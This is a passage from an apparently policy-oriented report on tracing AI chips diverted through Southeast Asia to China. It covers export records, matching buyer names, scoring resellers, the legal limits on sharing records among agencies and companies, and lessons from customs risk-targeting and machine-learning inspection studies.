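Foreign customs data can show what happened next. Reporters found Speedmatrix's shipments in Malaysian trade records, and C4ADS used similar data to trace chips to China. But coverage varies by country, and the named importer may be a customs broker. Borman said that BIS still lacked complete information on shipments leaving third countries and called this the "next inflection point" for the agency. Import volume alone is also a weak sign of risk. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a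 New Toaster* (2026) notes, and part of that demand came from data centers that rented computing power to Chinese companies, a practice many in the industry then thought was legal.

Company registries list directors, addresses and dates of formation. In some countries, outsiders can hardly access these records, and a customer can falsify the extracts it supplies, so Avellar and Grunewald would assign registry checks to auditors with local expertise. Even an authentic extract may not show who runs a company, because a listed director may be a nominee who lends a name but has no part in running it.

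Warranty and repair records are rare but useful, as the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai showed. At the low replacement rate Avellar and Grunewald cite, most chips will never produce a repair record, and owners of diverted chips have good reason not to file a claim. A claim from an unexpected country deserves a quick look, but the address may only be that of a regional repair depot.

Power and floor space offer a check that doesn't depend on the seller's paperwork. A server with eight H100 chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so a site with 2 megawatts of power can run at most 200 servers, and fewer after accounting for cooling. The comparison is fairest when it uses power the utility has already connected, because a growing company may buy servers for an unfinished building. A lease is weaker evidence, since the defendants in the New York case allegedly forged theirs.

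None of these sources lists what is in a building today. BIS's own records show cumulative shipments, and its recordkeeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs. Operators in the Data Center Validated End User program did have to keep such logs and report twice a year, but the November 2026 rule abolished the program.

### Three spellings of one buyer

Suppose the reviewer searches for the Malaysian cloud company and finds four records, each covering different servers. The names and numbers are invented. "Sdn Bhd" marks a Malaysian private company.

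| Source | Buyer's name | Registration number | Address | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export filing | Xinlin Compute Sdn Bhd | – | 7 Jalan Teknologi, Johor | 150 |
| Server builder's invoice | Sin Lim Compute Sdn Bhd | 2023-417 | – | 130 |
| Distributor's report | Hsin-lin Computing | 2023-417 | No. 7, Jln Teknologi, Johor | 120 |
| Distributor's report | Xinlin Computer Trading Sdn Bhd | 2016-088 | Penang | 12 |

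A matching program would normally start by converting the names to lower case and removing hyphens, spaces, legal forms and generic words such as "compute" and "trading". That leaves *xinlin*, *sinlim*, *hsinlin* and *xinlin*. It would then count the letters it must change, add or delete to turn one name into another. The names on the invoice and in the Johor distributor's report are each two edits away from the export filing's *xinlin*, while the Penang trader's name matches it exactly, so a program that compared only names would pick the wrong company.

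The three Johor spellings are the same two Chinese characters written in Roman letters. One follows the mainland's standard system, one the Hokkien pronunciation common in Malaysia, and one an older system still found in Taiwan. A program with a table of such variants would treat all three as possible matches, then compare the other columns to confirm them. The invoice and the distributor's report share a registration number, and the distributor's report and the export filing share an address once the program expands "Jln" to "Jalan". The export filing and the invoice share only a similar name, so the distributor's report is needed to link them. The Penang company has a different registration number, so the program excludes it from the match.

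Splitting the Johor buyer into three records would hide the most useful warning sign, that it has ordered more servers than its site can power. If its site has 2 megawatts of power, orders of 150, 130 and 120 servers would each look reasonable, because they would need 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2 megawatts. Together, the 400 servers would need 4 megawatts. Merging the Penang trader into the buyer's record would barely change the total, but it would count missed check-ins in Johor against a small company.

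A reviewer can leave a doubtful match unresolved if the risk score would be about the same whether the records belong to one company or two. But if combining them would raise the power a buyer's chips need from half of what its site can supply to twice what it can supply, someone should look up the company's registration. The program should also count serial numbers rather than rows, because one server can appear in an invoice, an export filing and a repair record.

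### Links between separate companies

Separate companies can act together, so analysts usually store the ties between them as a graph. Companies, people and addresses are points, and the lines between them mean "owns 30% of", "is a director of" or "sold servers to". Shi Bingjie, who prosecutors say was an officer of two Singapore companies that acquired 917 servers, would appear as one person with lines to two buyers, while a search by company name would show two seemingly unrelated buyers.

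A shared director or address is stronger evidence of a connection between companies when few others share it. A director who sits on 300 boards is probably a professional nominee, and hundreds of clients may use the same accounting firm's address. Without a limit on such widely shared links, the graph would connect nearly everybody to a suspect within a few steps. One simple remedy is to divide a link's weight by the number of companies that share it.

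BIS's Affiliates Rule would extend Entity List restrictions to foreign companies that are at least half owned, directly or through other companies, by listed parties. Stakes add up, so 30% held by one listed company and 20% by another would be enough, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. BIS has suspended the rule until January 10, 2027, under its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Even in force, the rule would not cover companies that a listed party controls through board seats without owning half. It would also exclude all American companies, including Aivres, the California firm that belongs to Inspur and supplied most of Megaspeed's chips. A graph used to triage alerts should therefore include more kinds of links than the rule does.

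### Measuring a reseller's record fairly

A reseller's history can be measured by dividing the number of chips confirmed as diverted by the number sold, but this rate is unreliable for small resellers. A reseller with one diverted chip out of ten sold has a rate of 10%, compared with 0.5% for a reseller with fifty out of ten thousand, but the 10% is based on a single chip.

Statisticians handle this by pulling each rate toward the average for all resellers, and pulling harder when there is less data:

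$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{x + m \cdot r}{n + m}$$

Here *x* is the number of chips confirmed as diverted, *n* the number sold, *r* the average rate across all resellers, and *m* the weight of that average, measured in chips. The table uses an invented average of 0.2%.

| | Small reseller | Large reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 1 of 10 | 50 of 10,000 |
| Raw rate | 10% | 0.5% |
| Adjusted rate, *m* = 100 | 1.09% | 0.50% |
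| Adjusted rate, *m* = 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |

Which reseller ranks higher depends on *m*, and the order reverses when *m* is about 330 chips. In principle, analysts can estimate *m* from how much the rates of established resellers differ. If those rates are all close to the average, a single bad chip at a new reseller is probably bad luck, and *m* should be large. With so few confirmed diversions, the estimate would be poor, so it would be sensible to check whether a reseller's rank stays the same across several values of *m*.

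The formula also wrongly treats chips as independent. All fifty diverted chips may have gone to one dishonest customer in one order, so analysts should count incidents as well as chips.

The number of chips checked matters at least as much. If officials had checked only 2,000 of the large reseller's 10,000 chips, the fifty diversions would be 2.5% of those checked, five times the raw rate. That figure could be too high if they had picked the most suspicious sales to check. A reseller whose customers nobody has inspected will have no confirmed diversions, however many chips were diverted. Only confirmed diversions belong in *x*, because counting raw alerts would penalize resellers whose customers have unreliable networks.

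A new reseller has no history, so the formula gives it the average rate. That is fair to honest newcomers, but it lets a smuggler escape a bad record by forming a new company. The graph of linked companies can limit this by applying part of the old firm's record to the new one when the same people run both.

### What the November 2026 rule adds

The rule that BIS issued in November partly covers two of the gaps above: sales made entirely abroad and the customers inside a data center. It took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

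The monthly reports cover sales to companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent. These sales are exempt from the license that other buyers now need in Malaysia, Singapore and three more countries. According to National Law Review, the reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the export classification, the product name and stock number, the quantity, the date, and the total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. The reporting duty also covers re-exports and transfers within a country, so BIS should learn of some resales that take place outside the United States.

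That list doesn't include serial numbers, so a reviewer would have to match an alert to a report by product, quantity and date, which is as ambiguous as matching it to an export filing. Reports are due on the first business day of the next month, so BIS might not learn of a sale on December 1, 2026, until January 4, 2027. That is soon enough for most missed check-ins. A
larger limitation is that the reports cover buyers with American headquarters, who are presumably among the less risky buyers. Other buyers in the five countries will have license files, which name an end user but don't prove delivery. The five countries don't include India, one of the countries through which C4ADS traced chips to China.

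The customer records cover more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership by persons in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Suppliers must obtain and keep records of a foreign data center's own customer checks. If the data center won't provide them, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the problem before the sale, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

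These records could explain an alert, or cast doubt on a chip that passes every location check, but they stay in the supplier's files until BIS asks for them. One exception is computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. To use that exclusion, the supplier must send BIS the customer's name, the total TPP and an account of its checks. Suppliers must also tell recipients in writing that certain later changes of use need authorization, which will make it hard for a data center that has received the notice to claim it didn't know.

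### Chip registries and transfer notices

Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS registry of chip serial numbers and owners. It would replace most of the chain in the first table with a single lookup and let BIS compare what different companies reported about the same chip. Ideally it would include re-exports from third countries, but that would require help from resellers and governments, who may not cooperate. Registries also become outdated as chips fail and operators replace them. Because a smuggler can move a serial-number sticker to another machine, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using the number as a first screen, then confirming the chip's identity by switching it on and testing its cryptographic key.

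Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security earlier proposed a way to keep such a database current. Companies would notify BIS within a month of beginning any transaction that involves a foreign place or company and changes the owner or location of more than 100 controlled items, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*. The requirement would apply to items under export classification 4A090, which covers servers and other assemblies containing advanced chips. Grunewald and Fist also recommended regular audits of distributors' sales data.

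The threshold of 100 servers is high enough that a company could sell 800 chips, at eight per server, without a notice, and a smuggler could split a larger order to stay below it. The first installment of the Gatekeeper network's Lenovo order was only 32 baseboards. The shipments C4ADS traced averaged $268,000, or about a dozen chips at the price the Gatekeeper network paid. A lower threshold would catch more of these sales but also bring in far more reports from small, honest buyers.

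A notice requirement would give BIS the name of the last company that admitted to having the chip, even though a smuggler would not report a sale to China. Gigabyte traced the Shanghai servers to a Malaysian customer but no further, and that customer could say it had resold them. Under a notice requirement, the customer would have had to report the next owner if the sale was large enough. If it failed to report, BIS could have pursued that violation without first proving how the servers reached China.

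## Legal limits on combining and sharing the records

A BIS reviewer tracing the missing chip from Johor would want the server builder's sales records, the export filing, the reseller's invoices and any bank report on the payments. US law allows BIS to get most of these records, but makes it much harder for BIS to share them with a chipmaker, a foreign government or a private auditor. A risk score that uses all of them would therefore have to be calculated inside the government.

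### From chipmakers to BIS

BIS's main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act's *Enforcement* section in the U.S. Code lets the Commerce Department require "books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to the Act and subpoena people who refuse. A federal court can punish continued refusal as contempt. BIS's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities* says the power covers exporters, carriers, intermediate buyers and end users, and that agents may ask for invoices, packing lists and correspondence. Neither text requires prior evidence of diversion, so a failed location check would be enough reason to request records. BIS's May 2025 request for Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed is an example of what it can seek.

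BIS can obtain only records that exist. Its *Recordkeeping* rules make companies keep contracts, correspondence and financial records for five years after an export, or after any later resale or diversion they know about. A general clause covers other records that a company makes or obtains about an export, so it should cover a packing list with chip serial numbers. But the rules explicitly require serial numbers only for firearms, and they exempt most warranty certificates. It is less clear whether they cover a log of location checks made months after the sale.

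The strongest alerts may already trigger a duty to report. Another section of the U.S. Code requires people who made statements to the Commerce Department in connection with a license to notify it in writing when they learn something that would lead a "reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed. If a license application places a chip in Johor and the chip's reply comes from Hong Kong, the exporter would probably have to tell BIS. A missing reply would rarely trigger the duty. The duty also wouldn't apply to the many chips in Malaysia that have no license file.

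Under the Act, information that companies give BIS is exempt from public-records requests unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can also obtain the information, but the committee may not disclose confidential submissions unless the full committee decides that keeping them secret is against the national interest. BIS therefore can't promise a chipmaker that only BIS staff will see its alerts.

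Questioning a suspect too early can also complicate a prosecution. Under the Act, the privilege against self-incrimination does not excuse people from answering, but individuals who claim it receive immunity, which generally stops prosecutors from using their answers against them. At the triage stage, starting with a company's records would usually be safer.

### What would need a new rule or law

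These powers let BIS ask about one case at a time. BIS would need a new reporting requirement to receive reports of every failed check automatically. The Act already authorizes such requirements, requires the department to keep their cost down, and exempts BIS from the usual duty to seek public comment before issuing a rule. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, before the comment period. BIS could probably use a similar rule to make exporters report failed checks, without new legislation.

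License conditions could be even quicker. BIS already requires serial numbers in the export filings for some temporary firearms exports, and can require them for other firearms exports through a license condition. A similar condition on chip licenses would let a reviewer match a chip to its exact filing. The condition could apply to most sales to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries in the November rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also includes the United Arab Emirates, where the rule exempts transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

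Such a condition would not cover sales that are exempt from licensing. Law firms also disagree about who must file the monthly reports on sales to US-headquartered buyers. Morrison Foerster says the exporter or later seller must file them, while Katten says the recipient must. BIS would need to settle who must file before it could treat a missing report as a warning sign about either company.

Huizenga's June version of the Chip Security Act would expand BIS's present powers by letting the department require anyone involved in a chip's design, sale, distribution or physical security to supply information for a standing record of the chip's location and end user. But it would not apply to chips inside the United States, and the existing Act is about exports. A duty to register chips at their first domestic sale, which could have helped in the Gatekeeper case, would probably need another statute.

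### Which failed checks companies would have to report

BIS would receive quite different sets of alerts under the different versions and descriptions of the Chip Security Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* describes an earlier version, under which companies would keep the location data and notify authorities only if they had "credible evidence of diversion or tampering". Elsewhere, the group describes companies notifying the government "after confirming a diversion", which is a much higher standard.

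The table applies four triggers to a hypothetical chip that is supposed to be in Johor. In one column, the chip responds to a landmark server in Jakarta within 1 millisecond, which puts it within 150 km of the city.

| Version | Trigger | No reply | Answers near Jakarta | Answers near Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committee text | The check fails to confirm that the chip has not gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | Report, after time for repairs | Probably no report | Report |
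| June amendment | The same, if the Commerce Department chooses to require it | Depends on the final rule | Probably no report | Depends on the final rule |
| Action Fund's account of the earlier bill | Credible evidence of diversion or tampering | Rarely a report | Probably a report | Report |
| Reuters summary | Suspicion that prohibited users have the chip | Rarely a report | Only if the user seems to be prohibited | Probably a report |

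The Jakarta column shows a gap in both House wordings. Huizenga's text defines destinations of concern as countries under a US arms embargo, plus any others the Commerce Secretary names. A check that places a chip near Jakarta shows that it is not in China, which satisfies the text even though the chip is in the wrong country and may be on its way to China. The Secretary could name Indonesia a destination of concern, but that would be a drastic way to catch a few misplaced chips. It would be simpler for the final rule to make a mismatch between a chip's stated and measured locations a separate reason to report.

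### From BIS to chipmakers

BIS may know more about a buyer than any single seller does, but it can tell the seller very little. *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, the Census Bureau's rule on export filings in the eCFR, lets an exporter get back only what it filed itself. Nvidia could not use the filings to learn how many servers Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo had shipped to one customer. The rule also bars the server builders from giving copies of their filings to Nvidia or any other nongovernmental entity for any purpose. The ban covers the official filing, so it appears to leave them free to share their own invoices.

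Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses confidential business information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. This information would normally include a rival's prices and customer list. The Commerce Secretary can authorize the release of export filings and other export-control records in the national interest. The Secretary could use this authority to let BIS warn Nvidia that a buyer has ordered more chips in total than its power supply can run, without naming the other sellers.

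A question from BIS can also serve as a warning. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the month after BIS asked for its sales records. But if the buyer learns of the question, it has time to move chips or prepare dummy servers.

### From customs and foreign governments to BIS

Customs records are the easiest to obtain. The 2018 Act directs federal officials to share information relevant to export enforcement with the agencies that enforce the controls, unless doing so would expose intelligence or law-enforcement sources. Under the Census rule, detecting and investigating export violations are official uses of filings. BIS can therefore compare every alert with every filing without asking the exporter.

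Tax returns are an exception because the tax code has its own disclosure rules. A return might have quickly shown that Hao Global's purchases were too large for its business, but BIS can't get one through the Act's sharing provisions.

Under a separate duty in BIS's rules, a carrier that discovers an export violation involving cargo in its control must immediately notify both BIS and whoever physically holds the shipment. Notifying the holder could alert a smuggler whose warehouse has the cargo.

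No US law can make Malaysia's customs service answer BIS. If the service shares import records under an international agreement, the 2018 Act protects them from public release. BIS normally can't give foreign governments export filings in return. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export information may not be disclosed to foreign entities* reports that foreign governments were increasingly asking for filings, and that the Census Bureau reminded exporters not to provide them. Exporters may instead give a foreign government the filing's transaction number. Malaysian officials couldn't use the number to read the filing, but they could send it to BIS, which could look the filing up.

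Serial numbers come from company records, not export filings, so the Census rule would not stop BIS from asking Malaysia about a list of missing chips. BIS might still need authorization to disclose the list if the seller considers it confidential.

### From banks to BIS

Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, banks must report to the Treasury Department suspicious transactions that may involve a violation of law. A report could cover the deposit money that passed through Hao Global to Lenovo. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects these reports. Under FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010), government officials may disclose a report only to fulfill official duties. Export enforcement should qualify, so BIS could probably use the reports to rank alerts.

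The secrecy also covers "any information that would reveal the existence" of a report, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which limits how BIS could share the score. If BIS sent Nvidia a score that jumped from 20 to 80 overnight, with no new shipment or failed check, Nvidia could guess that a bank had reported the buyer. BIS would need to calculate a separate score, without bank reports, for anyone outside the government.

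The facts behind a bank's suspicious activity report are easier to use than the report itself. BankersOnline's *Disclosure of SARs and Underlying Suspicious Activity* explains that federal law does not prevent an appropriate disclosure of those facts, as long as nothing implies that a report exists. An investigator could therefore seek the wire records and confront a buyer with them without mentioning the bank's report.

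### Access for private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could build a platform to give accredited auditors secure access to export filings. The Census rule is an obstacle because the auditors would be private companies. The Commerce Secretary could find that their access is in the national interest and attach safeguards. BIS might instead hire the auditors itself, since the rule seems to be written on the assumption that government contractors will handle filings, and it makes them liable to civil penalties for disclosure. An auditor working for the exporter would still need the Secretary's finding.

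Without either arrangement, an auditor could check the exporter's invoices, packing lists and location logs with the exporter's consent. The auditor would then be able to find a missing serial number or a false lease, but not what the same buyer had bought from other sellers. Bank reports would pose another problem, because an auditor who learned of one could reveal its existence just by asking about the payment.

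### Foreign law and customer contracts

BIS claims wide authority abroad. Its recordkeeping rules require people outside the United States to produce any records they must keep under US export rules, and its agents may inspect controlled goods in any country. The Federal Register (2020) notice for the rule on these activities adds that BIS must conduct investigations abroad "consistent with applicable law". In practice, a US court order is hard to enforce against a Singapore reseller with no staff or assets in the United States. BIS can refuse the reseller future licenses, but that won't give BIS the reseller's past invoices.

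Data-protection laws mostly cover information about people. They cover the names of a company's directors and a cloud provider's individual customers, but usually not a chip's serial number or location. Under Article 48 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign authority's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, although a company may have other lawful grounds to send the data.

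Data-localization laws require certain data to stay in a country. A related restriction, Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, bars organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement without official approval. So a mainland Chinese reseller could have a legal as well as a commercial reason not to answer BIS.

To deal with some of these conflicts, Huizenga's text would require the department to explain how its proposed rules can work in countries with privacy or localization laws, and to be flexible where those laws call for new approaches. An operator could, for example, keep its full location logs in Malaysia and send BIS only the serial numbers of chips that failed. This should work for most alerts, but a reviewer who doubted the result would still need access to the logs.

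Contracts can also restrict sharing, because cloud providers commonly promise to keep customers' information confidential unless the law requires disclosure. Whether this exception covers a US demand to a Malaysian operator would depend on the contract's wording and on local courts. A chipmaker could avoid the question by requiring buyers to consent to location checks and disclosure as a condition of sale. But a company that later bought a server from a reseller would not have signed that contract, so each seller would have to pass the condition on.

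### Designs that share less

Companies and agencies don't have to put all their records in one place to rank alerts. An invented example shows how much accuracy each alternative might cost. Suppose 100 diversions raise alerts:

- In 40, the buyer looks suspicious from one seller's records.
- In another 35, it takes several sellers' records.
- In the last 25, it takes government records, such as a bank report.

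Suppose also that 30 of the 100 buyers are already on a BIS watch list, but simple name matching would miss 10 of them because of different spellings.

| Design | Hidden from BIS | Hidden from companies | Diversions it could flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company scores its own alerts and reports the high ones | Low-scoring alerts and their customers | Other sellers' customers and government records | 40 |
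| BIS sends companies a watch list | Customers who don't match the list | BIS's reasons for suspicion | 20 |
| A private third party joins company records and reports high scores | Low-scoring alerts and their customers | Other sellers' customers and government records | 75 |
| BIS receives and joins everything | Nothing that the companies recorded | Other sellers' customers and government records | 100 |

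These are upper limits, since reviewers would also have to find the diversions among the false positives.

Having each company score its own alerts protects honest customers best, because BIS never learns about most of them. But the Johor cloud company in the previous section would probably go undetected, because no single seller sees that the cloud company's combined orders exceed its power supply. A company could also set its threshold too high, out of carelessness or to protect a good customer. BIS could limit this by using its existing powers to demand the records behind a random sample of low-scoring alerts.

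A watch list finds only buyers whom BIS already suspects, and every company that receives it learns who they are. That would be dangerous if someone inside a seller were helping the buyer, as prosecutors allege in the New York case. BIS could replace each entry with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same text and can't be directly reversed. But a recipient could work out the entries by hashing possible ones and looking for matches. The registration numbers in the Johor example consist of a year and three digits, so 20 years of companies would have only 20,000 possible numbers, which an ordinary laptop could hash in less than a second.

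A cryptographic method called private set intersection is safer because it lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Its basic form still needs exact matches, so "Xinlin" and "Sin Lim" would count as different buyers unless both sides standardized the names first.

A private third party could add up the Johor company's orders without showing any seller the others' sales, but it could not normally hold export filings or bank reports, so 25 of the diversions would still look legitimate. Holding nearly every seller's customer list would also make it an obvious target for hackers. Another federal agency could add up the orders and have access to the filings, but companies worried about government surveillance might see little difference between that agency and BIS.

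A better compromise may be for companies to report every alert they can't resolve, but to include only the serial number, the kind of alert, the export filing's transaction number and the company's own score. BIS would already have the filing, which names the buyer, so it could add up other exporters' shipments to that buyer and check bank reports without collecting anyone's invoices. It would demand fuller records only for alerts that still ranked high.

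This could keep most of the accuracy of full sharing for chips exported directly to their end user. It would work less well for the Johor chip, because the export filing names the Singapore reseller, not the cloud company.

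## How customs agencies choose which shipments to inspect

Customs agencies can open only a small share of shipments, so they already combine traders' filings with government records to rank shipments by risk. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has done this for more than twenty years, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined its work several times. Researchers have also tested machine-learned rankings on millions of customs records with known outcomes, which nobody can yet do for chips.

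### The Automated Targeting System

CBP's ranking software is called the Automated Targeting System. For a shipment entering the United States, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. Companies send data in advance. Ocean carriers must submit their cargo lists at least 24 hours before loading at a foreign port, and importers file further details. Air carriers provide six items from the cargo list before loading, according to FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs*.
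2. The system compares these data with law-enforcement and intelligence records, as DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) describes, and applies a set of rules. Each rule carries its own weight.
3. The weighted rules produce a risk score, which CBP classes as low, medium or high.
4. An officer known as a targeter looks at the shipment's data. CBP policy generally requires this for every medium-risk and high-risk shipment, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security*, an audit from 2012.
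5. The officer can release the shipment, hold it, order an X-ray or similar scan, or have staff open it. Officers can also waive the examination of a high-risk shipment.

CBP keeps its rules secret, but an invented example shows how such a score could work. Suppose a first-time importer adds 20 points, a roundabout route adds 25, a vague description of the goods adds 30, and scores of 70 or more count as high risk. A shipment with all three traits scores 75, so an officer must review it. The score is not a probability, so 75 points doesn't mean a 75% chance of contraband, and the shipment may be far more or far less than three times as risky as one with 25 points.

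The system also covers goods leaving the country, according to a Department of Homeland Security privacy notice. The US government therefore already has software that could score outgoing chip shipments, though the published audits mostly concern imports.

The European Union's counterpart, Import Control System 2, also collects data before goods arrive, and for air and sea containers before loading. It allows a wider range of early responses. Customs officers can ask the carrier for missing information, ask for the cargo to be screened, or forbid loading if they suspect an immediate threat. National customs services share the filing system but each analyse the risks and make their own decisions. For chip alerts, the request for information is the most useful part to copy, because it takes little effort and would settle many innocent cases.

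World Customs Organization (WCO) guidance describes risk management as a cycle in which agencies identify risks, rank them, act on them and use the results to revise the ranking. The WCO's main treaty on customs procedures, the Revised Kyoto Convention, tells agencies to measure how well traders comply overall. WCO News describes an example in six customs offices that handle nearly 90% of one country's commercial consignments. Analysts there use the results of inspections and later audits to update the risk settings.

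### What auditors found in the US system

CBP repeatedly fell short on that last step, learning from results. In 2004, port officials told GAO that they could inspect every container the system marked as high-risk. After asking for the paperwork, GAO doubted that CBP's data could document those inspections. CBP also had no adequate way to test whether people who took its national targeting course were competent targeters.

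Two years later, GAO's *Cargo Container Inspections* reported that CBP still lacked key controls it needed to be reasonably sure the system picked out the containers most likely to hold smuggled weapons of mass destruction. *Cargo Targeting and Examinations* (2010), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that officers used their own discretion and inconsistent processes when they examined cargo. It recommended that CBP define its terms better and document why it changed a rule and how it tested the change, and CBP agreed.

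In 2012, eight years after audits of the targeting system began, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) was still recommending that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) regularly assess how well the system's weights worked. This is difficult partly because CBP has presumably had few or no real weapons of mass destruction to test the weights against. Without confirmed cases, an agency cannot calculate its recall, the share of real threats it catches, even if it knows how many containers it opened.

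Records of the final decision were another weak point. When GAO later followed up on selected high-risk shipments from fiscal 2013, CBP's records identified some as waived and others as neither examined nor waived. If CBP had recorded every decision, the second group would be empty. An officer may have examined a shipment in that group and forgotten to record it, or nobody may have looked at it, and anyone trying to learn from the data can't tell which from these records alone.

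CBP officials told GAO (2017) that an extra set of filings from importers and carriers helped them find high-risk cargo. GAO found it hard to measure how much the filings had directly improved targeting, but pointed out that CBP could easily have counted the containers that appeared on ships' stow plans but on no cargo list. Carriers must supply these plans, which show where each container sits on a ship. BIS could similarly count the alerts that reviewers would have closed without a given record, such as a reseller's invoice.

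### What a machine-learned ranking can achieve

CBP officials choose the rules and weights. A machine-learning model instead derives them from past inspections, so it needs many inspections with trustworthy results. Nigeria had these because its customs service inspected nearly everything.

*DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) used 1.9 million Nigerian import records from 2013 to 2017. The fraud in these records was mostly undervaluation, which means declaring too low a price to save duty. The paper's model, also called DATE, first builds decision trees that combine several facts about a shipment, such as its weight and its ratio of tax to value. It then learns which combinations matter for a given importer and type of goods, and predicts both the chance of fraud and the extra duty an inspection would raise.

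The researchers trained DATE on records from earlier years and tested it on 276,440 records from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent. If inspectors had opened only the 1% of shipments that DATE ranked highest, about 2,760, they would have found about 2,560 frauds. That is 92.7% of the shipments opened and 41% of all the fraud. A random 1% would have contained about 62 frauds.

The abstract reports 92.7% precision and recovery of 49.3% of the recoverable revenue, but these figures come from different versions of the ranking. Sorting by chance of fraud gave the 92.7% precision and recovered 45% of the revenue. Sorting by expected revenue recovered the 49.3% but lowered precision to 82%. An agency that ranks chip alerts would also have to choose between prioritizing the most likely diversions and the largest ones.

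The hit rate fell quickly further down the list. The top 5% held 86% of the fraud. Inspecting the top 10% instead would have taken 13,800 more inspections and found about 235 more frauds, a hit rate of 1.7%.

Simpler methods varied widely in precision. Choosing the most expensive shipments gave 2.8% precision in the top 1%, barely better than chance. Choosing importers with the highest past fraud rates gave 11.4%, perhaps because raw rates are unreliable for small importers, as they are for small resellers. A standard decision-tree program reached 90.0%, almost as good as DATE. Most of the gain therefore came from combining facts about a shipment rather than from DATE's new design.

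The model may have learned to spot officers' corrections, because for fraudulent shipments the Nigerian system supplied the values officers had corrected after inspection instead of those the importer first declared. Kim and colleagues tried to undo this by cutting the values of fraudulent shipments by about 40%, and precision stayed above 92%. But this adjustment is valid only if officers had raised the values by roughly similar proportions. Only a trial on fresh declarations could remove the doubt.

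### Why agencies keep random inspections

Once an agency stops inspecting every shipment, its model learns only from the shipments the model selects. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) simulated this using records from three African countries that had inspected nearly all their imports. The simulation began with one month of data and lowered the inspection rate to 10% over several weeks. From then on, the model was retrained every week, and the only new results it received were for shipments it had picked.

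One strategy inspected only the shipments with the highest scores. The other used 90% of its inspections on high-scoring shipments and 10% on shipments picked at random. The table shows the revenue each strategy recovered, as a share of what perfect selection could have recovered with the same number of inspections.

| Country | Period | Import records | Fraud rate | High scores only | One-tenth random |
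|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2013–2016 | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 2013–2017 | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 2015–2019 | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In two countries the random checks made almost no difference, but in country T performance fell sharply without them. Trade there had changed, with the main source country for one group of goods shifting within a few years, and the model kept selecting importers already in its data. The evidence is less independent of the DATE study than it looks, because country N's data match the Nigerian data in size, dates and number of importers.

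In country T, exploratory inspections found little fraud themselves but helped the model select other shipments more accurately. Two strategies each made about 411,000 inspections. One selected shipments only by high scores, covered 1,392 importers and had a hit rate of about 12%. The mixed strategy used 41,100 of its inspections for exploratory checks, which found fraud only 5.8% of the time, or about 2,400 cases. But these checks covered 8,744 importers, and training the model on their results raised the hit rate of the strategy's other inspections to about 30%. Overall, the mixed strategy caught about 114,500 frauds, compared with 48,400 for the high-score strategy.

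One importer had declared 59 shipments over two and a half years, eight of them fraudulent, and none had been inspected in the simulation. An exploratory check then found a fraudulent one, and the retrained model caught later frauds by the same importer, while the strategy that used only high scores never caught them.

The share of inspections to set aside for exploratory checks depends on how fast the trade changes. The best share was 1% in country M and 30% in country T. On an artificial dataset covering a single year, random checks slightly reduced revenue, from 30.3% to 29.1% of the maximum, so the benefit may take longer than a year to appear. In country T, more elaborate ways of choosing exploratory checks did only slightly better than random selection, and Kim and colleagues advise agencies to start with a simple method.

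*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study, added a fourth country and used software to adjust the exploratory share. The software calculates a drift score between 0 and 1 from how much incoming declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks. It then considers only exploratory shares within 0.25 of that score and favors those that have worked well before. Again, each country needed a different share.

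Insurers face the same problem when they choose claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that always investigating the claims that seem most likely to be fraudulent can stop a model from ever learning correctly. It proposes a weighted lottery that usually selects the highest-ranked claims and occasionally selects the lowest-ranked ones. Random checks also let a customs agency estimate how common fraud is among shipments it would otherwise leave uninspected, and make it harder for smugglers to work out which shipments will avoid inspection.

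### Field results are still thin

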